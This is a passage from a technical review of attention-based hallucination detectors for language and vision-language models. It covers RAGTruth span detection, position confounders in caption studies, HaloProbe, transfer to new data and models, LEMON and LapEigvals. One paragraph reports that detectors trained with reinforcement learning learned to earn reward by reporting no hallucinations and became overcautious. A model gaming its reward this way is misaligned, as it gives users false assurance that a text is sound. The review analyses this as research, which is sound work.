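The norm-weighted variant multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. The corrected weights don't consistently predict hallucination better than the uncorrected ones, though they would be expected to if hallucination shows in how much content passes between tokens. On summaries, the correction raised scores by 1.8 points with Llama and lowered them by 1.6 with Qwen. It made almost no difference on data-to-text, and on questions it lowered scores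 by 0.7 with Llama and 1.9 with Qwen. Differences of this size could easily come from chance in training.

The correction changed which tokens the detector marked. On questions with Llama, raw weights gave a precision of 47.7% and a recall of 68.7%, while norm-weighted attention gave 57.4% and 54.0%. The F1 scores are nearly the same, but the detector marks far more text with raw weights.

The correction might matter less here than in a heatmap, where large weights on short vectors can mislead a reader. A trained classifier standardises every feature and learns how much each should count, using all the heads together. If a head's weights predict hallucination, the classifier can use them whether they correspond to a large contribution or a negligible one. The tie is therefore weak evidence about which version better describes what a head does.

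### Additions and contradictions

RAGTruth distinguishes information that is missing from the source from statements that contradict it, and divides each group into subtle and evident cases. The table gives percentage recall with Llama. It omits subtle contradictions, which make up only 112 tokens of the test data.

| Task | Type | Hallucinated tokens | Raw weights | Norm-weighted | Fine-tuning |
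|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | subtle addition | 1,020 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Questions | evident addition | 4,742 | 74.4 | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| Questions | evident contradiction | 501 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Data-to-text | subtle addition | 595 | 29.4 | 37.8 | 35.8 |
| Data-to-text | evident addition | 3,118 | 50.5 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Data-to-text | evident contradiction | 3,580 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 43.7 |
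| Summaries | subtle addition | 187 | 65.2 | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| Summaries | evident addition | 2,067 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| Summaries | evident contradiction | 1,160 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 |

In answers and summaries, the detector finds about half or more of the invented additions but few contradictions. In business descriptions, it finds contradictions more often than additions. Ogasa and Arase infer that the difficulty of detecting each type depends on the task. The fine-tuned model also misses nearly all contradictions in answers and does much better with them in business descriptions, which supports this inference. Much of the pattern must therefore come from the data rather than from the use of attention.

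Hajji and colleagues found that attention over the input is better suited to detecting intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the input, and that methods that sample several answers are better suited to detecting extrinsic ones, which add information that is not in it. The results on RAGTruth do not follow this division. However, the detectors use different parts of the attention map, and a detector that uses only attention within the output does not directly measure attention to the input text that a statement contradicts.

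This makes the 65% recall on contradictions in business descriptions puzzling, especially since it accounts for nearly all of the detector's advantage in recall over fine-tuning on that task. The reader processes the source, so its vectors at the output tokens may contain traces of the conflict, which could affect how those tokens attend to one another. A simpler possibility is that the detector relies on topic, since the descriptions all follow much the same pattern. If models often get certain details wrong, such as opening hours or parking, a detector could score well by recognising sentences about those details, regardless of the source. Retraining the detector with the source hidden from the reader would test this. If recall stayed near 65%, the detector would be recognising topics where errors are common, not contradictions.

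### What the detector can show about the models

The only requirement for the detector to work is that the reader's attention differs between hallucinated and sound tokens in the same way in the training and test texts. The difference could arise because hallucinated spans contain more names and numbers, because they occur at certain positions, or because one of the six models hallucinates more and has a recognisable style. The same six models wrote the training and test texts, so relying on style would not lower the detector's score in this test.

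The weights do not have to show which tokens the reader relates, because the features average over all pairs that include a token and so discard the identity of its partners. In the example, "Oslo" gives weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 to the four tokens. If it gave 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 instead, its outgoing entropy would be the same, although the head would now appear to link it to "in" and not to "opened". Even if every large weight corresponded to a real relation, the detector could not use that fact. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, keep the pairs because they want to show a user which part of the source supports a given span of the output. Such a method does depend on the large weights pointing to the right tokens.

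Using a separate model to read the text creates a further gap. When Llama-3-8B reads a sentence that GPT-4 invented, its attention maps show how Llama processes the sentence, not why GPT-4 wrote it. Ogasa and Arase motivate their features with the claim that hallucination produces irregular attention, but the studies they cite for this examined models that were generating text. Their own experiment instead supports the claim that a second model attends differently to hallucinated text when reading it. The two effects may be related. For instance, a reader may process an unsupported date differently because the source makes other text more probable. But a detector could succeed using the reader's attention even if the writer's attention was ordinary when it made the error.

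Lookback Lens avoids this gap when it uses attention maps from the model that wrote the text. Those attention weights were part of the computation that produced the hallucination, so they could help explain it. Confirming that they do would require an intervention, like those on retrieval heads.

The multi-view detector can still be useful for detection without explaining why hallucinations occur, but its F1 of 55 is no reason to trust an attention heatmap from the same reader model.

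### Span detectors that do not use attention

If the goal is prediction, attention features should be compared with other methods, the most obvious of which is training a model on the text itself. Ballout, Jansma and colleagues (2025), in *FunghiFunghi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, fine-tuned SpanBERT to mark hallucinated spans in several languages, and used translation and synthetic examples to make up for scarce training data. Such a detector doesn't need access to the internals of any large model, including one used only to read the text.

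Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained language models to write out a comparison of the output with the source before listing the hallucinated spans. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each text and training strengthens the better ones. The reward for an attempt was its F1, or 1 if the model correctly reported no hallucinations. This reward was too easy to earn by reporting nothing, and the models became overcautious. Su and colleagues therefore halved the influence of texts without hallucinations.

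The next table compares F1 scores on RAGTruth. The scores for the attention detector and the first fine-tuned model are token-level and come from Ogasa and Arase. The others are character-level, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features, Qwen2.5-7B as reader | 50.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned by Ogasa and Arase | 58.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
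| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned by Su and colleagues | 51.3 | 54.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 56.4 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 54.8 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| o3, prompted without training | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted without training | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 |

The two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B differ by seven points on questions, although they used the same dataset. The counting method may explain part of this difference, but it is still a reason not to read much into the one- or two-point leads in the attention experiments.

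Reinforcement learning beats the attention features by a wider margin, five to nine points at the same model size. The gap is largest on summaries, one of the two tasks for which Ogasa and Arase recommend their method. Both approaches learned from RAGTruth's annotated spans, so labels alone don't explain the difference. The general-purpose models did less well. GPT-5 found 71% of the hallucinated text on average, but only 30% of what it marked matched the annotations. GPT-5 and o3 both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

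Attention features still require less computation. The reader processes the text once, without generating anything, and a small detector does the rest, while the model trained by reinforcement learning has to write out its reasoning for every text it checks. A company that screens millions of summaries might do well to run a small detector with an F1 of 42 first and a slower one on the summaries it flags, although the slower detector would never check summaries whose errors the first one missed entirely.

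An editor can also check the written reasoning. If the model writes that the source lists only two days of free admission, she can confirm this against the source in seconds, whether or not that sentence reflects how the model reached its verdict. The attention detector would instead give her the marked dates and 3,072 numbers for each token.

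## An attention signal reversed by word position

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate objects that aren't in the image they are describing. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that at most positions in a caption, a model attends to the image at least as much when it names a hallucinated object as when it names a correct one. Earlier detectors relied on the model's average attention to the image, which is misleading because it is lower for hallucinated objects.

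HaloProbe, the detector they built in response, labels single object tokens, such as "bottle" in "a cup and a bottle". If an object's name has several tokens, HaloProbe scores only the first. It therefore doesn't mark longer spans of a caption, such as "a bottle next to the sink".

### The assumption about image attention

The models in these studies convert an image into tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023) and place them before the text, so the same heads can attend to both image and words. A model that has just described a kitchen may add a refrigerator because kitchens usually have one. If it does so without using the image, low attention to the image should be a warning sign. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the reasoning behind several detectors.

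The best-known version comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. For each object token, they added up each head's weights on the image tokens, averaged these totals over the heads in a layer, and summed the averages over layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA's 32 layers. They called this the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR. In captions of 2,000 images, 4,397 real object tokens scored clearly higher than 1,842 hallucinated ones, and SVAR alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.74. Jiang and colleagues inferred that too little visual information reaches the hallucinated tokens. Their comparison pooled tokens from all caption positions.

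Hoang-Xuan and colleagues instead measured attention to the caption written so far and treated high values as the warning sign. Their score, PAS, sums these attention weights in the model's first layer. Since a head's weights sum to 1, attention to the earlier caption partly displaces attention to the image.

### How the average reverses

Zohrabi and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe 5,000 photographs from COCO, where annotators have marked objects of 80 common kinds. A program called CHAIR compared the objects in each caption with the annotations and labelled every mention correct or hallucinated. For each mention, the researchers averaged the attention to the 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. They then compared mentions at the same position in the caption.

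Attention to the image fell as the caption went on, for both correct and hallucinated objects. Hallucinated objects also tended to come later, possibly because the model begins to infer further objects from those it has already named, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Most hallucinated objects therefore appear where attention to the image is low for every object, which lowers their average attention. A comparison that reverses when groups are merged is an example of Simpson's paradox.

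The table shows the reversal with invented numbers.

| Objects | Attention early in caption | Attention late in caption | Share that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average attention is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for correct objects and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for hallucinated objects. Hallucinated objects receive more attention than correct ones in each half of the caption, but much less on average across the whole caption.

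A detector that flags low attention would still do better than chance on these data, with an AUROC of 0.64 if every object had exactly the attention shown for its group. Yet within either half, it would rank every pair in the wrong order. A detector that ignored attention and flagged late objects would have an AUROC of 0.80.

Attention probably declines partly because every new caption token takes a share of the same total weight, as also happens with attention to a source passage. But this can't explain all of the decline, because Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention fell rapidly in the first ten layers and was fairly stable in the last ten.

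### First and repeated mentions

At the same position in a caption, a model attends more to the image when it names a hallucinated object than when it names a real one. Much of this difference comes from a second confounder, whether the caption has already mentioned the object. A model attends more to the image when it first names an object than when it mentions it again. Captions often return to a real object, such as the woman at the centre of a photograph, but usually mention a hallucinated one only once. At any given position, a hallucinated object is therefore more likely than a real one to be a first mention.

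In the invented example, suppose that late in the caption every first mention has an attention of 0.13 and every repeated mention 0.08, whether or not the object is real. If 40% of the correct mentions and 80% of the hallucinated ones are first mentions, their averages are 0.10 and 0.12, as in the table, and the difference comes entirely from repetition.

In the real captions, the difference largely disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position. So their evidence also doesn't support the opposite rule, that high attention to the image is a sign of hallucination. It suggests that attention averaged over the middle layers adds little information about whether an object is real once position and repetition are known.

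*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports a similar result for later layers. In LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images, real and hallucinated objects received comparable amounts of image attention in layers 20 to 27. In one example, the attention for a hallucinated bowl converged on specific regions of the image, as it did for a real chair.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, criticise SVAR for a different reason. Weak attention scattered over many patches can add up to a large total, as can attention to an irrelevant patch that acts as an attention sink. They therefore measure how widely attention spreads over the image, and find that attention is more compact for real objects. A linear classifier using this measure reached F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.77 on three models. However, their layer-by-layer comparison pools all positions, so it has the same weakness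 as SVAR. If attention becomes more diffuse as a caption goes on, hallucinated objects will have more diffuse attention simply because they come later.

### Balanced training and a prior

Position and repetition are useful for detecting hallucination, but a classifier that receives them along with attention may learn little else because they are so easy to use. To address this, HaloProbe trains two models and combines their outputs.

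The first model, f, receives attention features from each of the 1,024 heads, three measures of the vision-language model's confidence in its next token, and the mention's position and repetition. The attention features are the average and the entropy of a head's weights on the 20 most attended patches, both when the vision-language model produces the token and at the following step. Before training, Zohrabi and colleagues repeat examples of the rarer class so that correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition. Position and repetition then cannot predict the class on their own, so f has to learn from the other features.

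The second model, g, receives only position and repetition. It learns from the original data how likely an object is to be correct given those two facts, which makes it a prior. The combined probability that the object is correct is

p = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

This is Bayes' rule. Because f learned from balanced data, f / (1 − f) estimates how much more probable the internal features are for a correct object than for a hallucinated one in the same circumstances. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, g / (1 − g), gives the final odds.

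Suppose f is 0.3 for two objects, so their internal features look somewhat suspicious. One appears early, where g is 0.95, and the other late, where g is 0.6. The first has a probability of 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) = 0.89 of being correct, and the second 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the first and flags the second, even though f is the same for both.

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with the 0.902 Jiang and colleagues reported for a classifier trained on the attention of individual heads. It did about as well on two other models from 2023, with 0.918 on Shikra and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4. The comparison with the earlier classifier is loose because each team used its own sample of COCO images. The difference in accuracy, 90.0% against 84.5%, is even less informative because about 30% of the object tokens in the earlier dataset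 were hallucinated, but only about 15% in the newer one. Labeling every object in the newer dataset as correct would give an accuracy of about 85%.

HaloProbe's F1 of 0.941 treats correct objects as the positive class, and calling every object correct would give about 0.92. The published precision and recall imply that the detector catches roughly 60% of the hallucinated objects, which is useful but much less impressive than the F1 suggests.

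### What individual heads add

Zohrabi and colleagues replaced groups of features with random noise to see how much each contributed.

| Features kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and model confidence | 0.828 |
| Attention by head and model confidence | 0.921 |
| Position, repetition and attention by head | 0.929 |
| All | 0.935 |

Adding each head's attention as a feature alongside position and repetition raises the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.929. Attention therefore contains information about hallucination that averaging hides, perhaps because attention is higher for correct objects in some heads and for hallucinated objects in others. Among first mentions, for example, attention in the first ten layers barely distinguished correct from hallucinated objects, while attention to the image in the last ten was sometimes higher for hallucinated ones.

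Leaving out position and repetition lowers the AUROC only to 0.921. This could mean that attention by head makes position unnecessary, though there are better readings of these scores.

That reading would be a mistake. Attention to the image falls as the caption grows, so a classifier can partly predict a word's position from the attention weights.

In a more informative test, correct and hallucinated objects were equally common at each position, and f alone still had an AUROC of 0.877. This is good evidence that the internal features, which are mostly attention, contain information about hallucination that position does not. The data were balanced only by position, so repetition may still have helped a little. Training on balanced data barely changed the AUROC (a model trained on the original data reached 0.876) but raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%.

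The researchers also built a test that reversed the usual pattern, taking hallucinated objects from positions 10 to 30 and correct ones from positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of them correctly, while an ordinarily trained classifier managed 52.7%, barely better than guessing. HaloProbe's prior works against it here because it makes early objects look correct and late ones hallucinated. The score is still modest, and a detector that relies on this prior could do badly on captions where hallucinations come early.

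Position and repetition mattered more when Zohrabi and colleagues used the detector to edit captions. They marked the objects it flagged and asked GPT-5 to delete them, which reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.6% to 17.6%. When the detector didn't use attention by head, the share was 20.0%, and without position and repetition it was 37.4%. But these figures don't show how many correct objects GPT-5 deleted with each version, and a detector that flags too many objects would also leave few hallucinations.

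### Raising attention to the image

None of these comparisons shows whether attention to the image influences what the model names. Jiang and colleagues tested this by increasing the attention scores of image tokens in layers 5 to 18, most strongly for patches that several heads scored highly. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while an F1 score for naming the right objects barely changed, from 76.7 to 76.1. The same change in layers 19 to 26 had no benefit.

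This is fairly strong evidence of influence, and it is compatible with the reversal. More attention to the image may prevent some hallucinations even if the model doesn't normally attend less to the image when it hallucinates an object.

Such interventions can also damage the text. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested an attention intervention on 500 captions, the proportion of redundant token pairs rose from 0.094 to 0.154, and the longest repeated stretch grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. In one caption, the model got stuck repeating "rice pilaf". Repetitive captions may contain fewer hallucinations partly because they contain less information, but this probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement Jiang and colleagues found, since the F1 score stayed stable.

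### Position as a detector on its own

Chen and colleagues tested how well word position alone can detect hallucinated objects. They used six models and 5,000 COCO images, and counted only the first mention of each object so that repetition could not affect the result. The table compares the AUROC of word position with the AUROCs of the two attention scores.

| Model | Position | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
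| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 |

On the three older models, counting tokens works about as well as measuring attention. On the other three, SVAR scores four or five points higher, so it seems to contain some information that position does not.

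Similar scores don't prove that the detectors rely on position, so Chen and colleagues also changed the captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they removed all the preceding sentences, which changes both the object's position and the text before it. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with text that suited the task but was unrelated to the image, which changes the preceding text but largely preserves the object's position. Comparing the two versions in LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed about 93% of the drop in SVAR's hallucination score to position, and 98% of the drop in PAS's score.

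The result for PAS is unsurprising, because its sum covers more tokens as the caption grows. Chen and colleagues also describe a prompt that makes this kind of detector perform close to chance. They did not test classifiers trained on individual heads, so their results don't contradict the finding that these heads add information.

### Length and position in text

Length can be a confounder in ordinary text too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines detectors that judge whole answers to factual questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama, variation in length among ten answers to the same question had an average AUROC of 0.751 over three datasets. Semantic entropy, an established method that compares the answers' meanings, scored slightly higher at 0.773. For Mistral, the average length of the ten answers scored 0.713, below semantic entropy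 at 0.732 but above the four other detectors compared.

Some of the detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* may largely be measuring answer length. Scores from Eigenscore, which measures how consistent a model's internal vectors are across several answers, had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. None of these detectors uses attention weights or marks spans, so the results don't show that attention-based span detectors have the same problem, but they are a reason to check for it.

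No study of hallucinated text spans seems to have run the caption studies' checks. Matys and colleagues let their classifier account for output length, and Ogasa and Arase correct incoming attention for position, but neither adjustment shows how well position alone would predict the labels. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess, because total attention to the source and the lookback ratio can move in opposite directions as the output gets longer.

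The closest study of longer stretches of text is still about captions. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict hallucinated objects from attention in the preceding tokens, and report AUROCs of 0.913 for Qwen3VL-8B and 0.905 for InternVL3.5-8B. Before hallucinated objects, attention to the image was lower in early layers but higher in middle and deep ones, which again contradicts the simple assumption.

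However, Hu and colleagues discarded every correct object that came after the first hallucinated one in a caption, because the model might already have been making errors by then. In such captions, all the remaining correct objects therefore come before all the hallucinated ones. This makes position an even better predictor than it was in the original captions, and their main results include no comparison with it. Their detector may have found real warning signs, but an AUROC of 0.91 on these data can't show that.

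For text, the first check would be to compute the AUROC of token position. This would not require running a language model, because RAGTruth's annotations already record where each hallucinated span begins and ends. Comparing hallucinated and sound tokens at matched positions would take more work, but it could use the attention maps that existing detectors already compute.

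## Attention detectors on new data and new models

Besides relying on position in the text, a hallucination detector can take the shortcut of recognising the task, which works if some kinds of task produce more hallucinations than others. Such a detector will fail on new data. A detector that depends on particular attention heads may also fail on a new model, even if both models' attention changes in much the same way when they hallucinate.

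### Recognising the task instead of the error

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined five detectors that judge whole responses. Of these, only ReDeEP uses attention. It combines how much attention certain heads give to the source with how strongly the feed-forward steps alter the model's vectors, on the assumption that hallucination becomes more likely as the first falls and the second rises.

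The other four are classifiers that use only the model's hidden states. One is SAPLMA, an established method. Two others are a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The fourth first passes the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each vector into a long list of features, most of them zero.

The table gives the AUROC on responses by Llama-2-7B. The first four columns are for RAGTruth, the dataset on which the researchers trained or tuned the detectors. The last is for SQuAD, a different set of questions.

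| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All of RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

ReDeEP scores 0.73 on the three tasks together, higher than its score on any one of them. On data-to-text, it does worse than guessing. The combined score is higher because Llama-2-7B hallucinates far more often on data-to-text, where it writes business descriptions. About 82% of the descriptions in the test set contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

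Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags only business descriptions, and flags all of them. Each task supplies a third of the responses, but the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the sound ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of hallucinated responses it flags and the share of sound responses it doesn't flag, here (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71. This nearly matches ReDeEP, although the rule uses only the response's task.

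A classifier could easily learn the same rule. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in a distinctive format, and a logistic regression on the model's last hidden state picked them out without error. This undermines any single score for the whole of RAGTruth, but not the span scores of Ogasa and Arase, who reported each task separately.

On SQuAD, all five detectors were close to chance. ReDeEP has only a few settings to tune, but their best values still depended on the dataset. On responses by Llama-3-8B to a third dataset, Dolly, it had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

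Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot currently generalise to new data. The evidence is strong for detectors based on hidden states but weaker for those based on attention, because it comes from only one method, which combines attention with another signal. Lookback Lens and AggTruth, which use attention alone, did better than chance on some new tasks, but their scores were modest and those tasks had the same kind of labels as the training data.

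One reason for such failures may be that the relation between a signal and hallucination reverses from one dataset to another. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, ran models over answers supplied with the datasets and measured the conductance of the attention maps, which is low when attention concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads widely. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, hallucinated answers had lower conductance than correct ones on HaluEval, a set of general questions, but slightly higher conductance on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. A detector that learned from HaluEval to flag low conductance would therefore do slightly worse than chance on MedHallu.

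The reversal is uneven, with a difference of 2.6 standard deviations on HaluEval and only 0.3 on MedHallu. Answer length also explains some of the reversal. The number of tokens in the answer has an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, where nearly all the long answers are hallucinated. When Dahlem and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of their attention measures fell by up to 0.28. The best measure still reached 0.84 on HaluEval, but they had used the labels to decide whether high or low values indicate hallucination. Making that decision on a new dataset would require labeling 50 to 100 examples.

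### Why heads have no fixed order

A new model presents a different problem, because heads at the same position in two models can behave differently. *LEMON* first tests this with the lookback ratio, which compares a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to earlier output. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, each generated a description of a restaurant that is closed on Mondays. Both descriptions wrongly listed it as open from Monday to Sunday. For the token "Sunday", the correlation between the two models' ratios, matched by layer and head, was 0.04 across the 1,024 heads. Head 13 of layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

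The token appeared at a different point in each description, so perfect agreement would be unlikely. But the result was typical of the 104 words that both models hallucinated, for which the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

The near-zero correlation does not show that the two models process hallucinated words differently. It would also arise if they had the same heads in a different order, and nothing in a transformer fixes that order. A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's own part of the output matrix and adds up the results:

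yᵢ = o⁽¹⁾ᵢ W⁽¹⁾ + o⁽²⁾ᵢ W⁽²⁾ + … + o⁽ᴴ⁾ᵢ W⁽ᴴ⁾

An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so swapping heads 3 and 13 in a layer, along with all their parameters, would leave the model's text exactly the same. Training therefore doesn't favor head 13 over other heads in the layer for a particular function. Researchers find induction and retrieval heads in many models, but they have to search for them in each one. In models whose heads share keys and values in groups, only reorderings that keep the groups together leave the output unchanged.

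This invented example shows how head order affects a detector. Models A and B have the same two heads in opposite order, and the numbers are lookback ratios.

| Model and token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, sound token | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A, hallucinated token | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B, sound token | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B, hallucinated token | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A detector trained on model A might learn to flag a token when head 1 falls below 0.3. It would never flag anything on model B if head 1 never falls below 0.3 there. A detector that flags a token when any head falls below 0.3 would work on both models, because its rule does not depend on a particular head.

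### A detector that ignores the order

LEMON applies this idea to complete attention maps. It treats the text as a graph, with pieces of text as nodes and attention weights as links, and processes it in five steps.

1. It discards weights between prompt tokens and weights below 0.1. It then merges the whole prompt into one node and groups the output into windows of eight tokens.
2. Each link between two nodes carries a table of weights, with one entry for every head in every layer. Each window also carries the weights that its tokens give themselves and the probabilities that the model gave those tokens.
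3. Each window adds up what arrives from the prompt and from earlier windows. A small network then processes the entry for each head, using the same parameters for all of them.
4. A small transformer passes information between windows, again separately but identically for each head.
5. LEMON averages the results over all heads and layers and turns the average into a score for the window.

Every head gets the same treatment before the average, so reordering the heads cannot change the score. A second version lets heads and layers exchange information but still ignores the order of heads within a layer. The order of layers does matter, because each layer works on the output of the one before, and swapping two would change the model. The second version assumes that a layer's absolute number matters little, since a signal in layer 20 of one model may appear in layer 25 of another. This is an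 assumption about how models resemble each other, whereas the freedom to reorder heads is exact.

The researchers trained LEMON on RAGTruth responses from five models and tested it on a sixth, with each of the six serving in turn as the new model. The labels for the three models that RAGTruth does not cover came from Qwen2.5-32B, a larger language model. The table gives the first version's AUROC, calculated separately for each of the three tasks and then averaged, so recognising the task cannot raise it.

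| New model | Token probability | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, heads matched | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.663 |
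| Average | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.694 |

A classifier using lookback ratios did barely better than guessing on a new model, as expected from the lack of correlation. First matching the new model's heads to those of the training models helped somewhat. LEMON did much better on the two Llama models, but on the other four its average lead over plain token probabilities was only about 0.04, and on Mistral-7B the lead was less than 0.01.

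LEMON uses token probabilities too, so these scores don't show what attention contributes. *LEMON* reports versions with some of the inputs removed:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention and token probabilities | 0.694 |
| Attention only | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| Both, but sensitive to the order of heads | 0.587 |

Attention alone does about as well as probabilities alone, and adding it to the probabilities raises the AUROC by 0.049, so the two inputs are partly complementary. However, about half of LEMON's lead over the plain probability baseline does not come from attention, because a trained network that receives only the probabilities already scores 0.645 instead of 0.598. Making the network depend on the order of heads lowers the AUROC by more than either difference, which is good evidence that LEMON's order-independent design solves a real problem.

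Position remains a possible confounder. The transformer in step 4 receives the position of each window. Removing this input barely lowered the score (to 0.689), but windows late in the text can receive input from more earlier windows in step 3, so the network could still infer their approximate position. Position would transfer easily to a new model because it does not depend on attention heads, but the main comparison includes no detector based on position alone.

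The researchers also tested LEMON on new models and new data at once, using answers that ten small models gave from memory, without a source text. Its average AUROC was 0.677, against 0.538 for token probabilities. The scores ranged from 0.551 on Phi-4-mini, where token probabilities did better, to 0.794 on SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model's score is based on at most 100 answers, so the individual scores are rough. The average is well above chance, which is evidence that some detectors built on a model's internals can generalise, but it is far too low to mark errors reliably.

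### What a graph keeps of the relations between tokens

A detector can start from a graph and then discard the links between nodes, even though those links make graphs seem well suited to the idea that attention relates tokens. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, hypothesised that a bottleneck in the flow of information might cause hallucination. Mathematicians often study bottlenecks through the eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian, a matrix that combines the links with a total for each node. The resulting detector, LapEigvals, judges whole answers using these eigenvalues, a short list of numbers that summarise the matrix.

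Finding eigenvalues usually takes a lot of computation. In a model that reads from left to right, however, all the weights lie on or below the diagonal of the map, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries. For a text of T tokens, the eigenvalue that belongs to token j is

λⱼ = (1 / (T − j + 1)) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ − αⱼⱼ

where the sum runs from i = j to T. This is the average incoming attention that Ogasa and Arase use, without their correction for position, minus the weight that the token gives itself. For the invented map of "opened in central Oslo" from the discussion of their detector, it gives:

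| Token | opened | in | central | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight received | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weight on itself | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

LapEigvals sorts these numbers and keeps the largest, up to 100 per head. If it kept two, a logistic regression would receive 0.05 and 0.00 from this head. The input would not include which token 0.05 belongs to ("central") or which tokens attended to it.

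On answers by Llama-3.1-8B to six sets of questions, LapEigvals had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.89. Binkowski and colleagues compared it with the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are the weights that tokens give themselves. These had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals scored 0.889 and the attention eigenvalues scored 0.843. Most of the performance can therefore be achieved without using the weights between different tokens. The comparison does not include answer length, which *The Illusion of Progress* found to predict errors about as well as some established detectors.

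When Binkowski and colleagues trained LapEigvals on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC dropped about as much as that of the other attention features. All of them transferred poorly to or from TruthfulQA, a small set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A LapEigvals detector trained on one model also won't work on a model with a different number of layers or heads. Even if the two models had the same number of each, its logistic regression would apply the weight it learned for each head to whichever head is in the same position in the new model.

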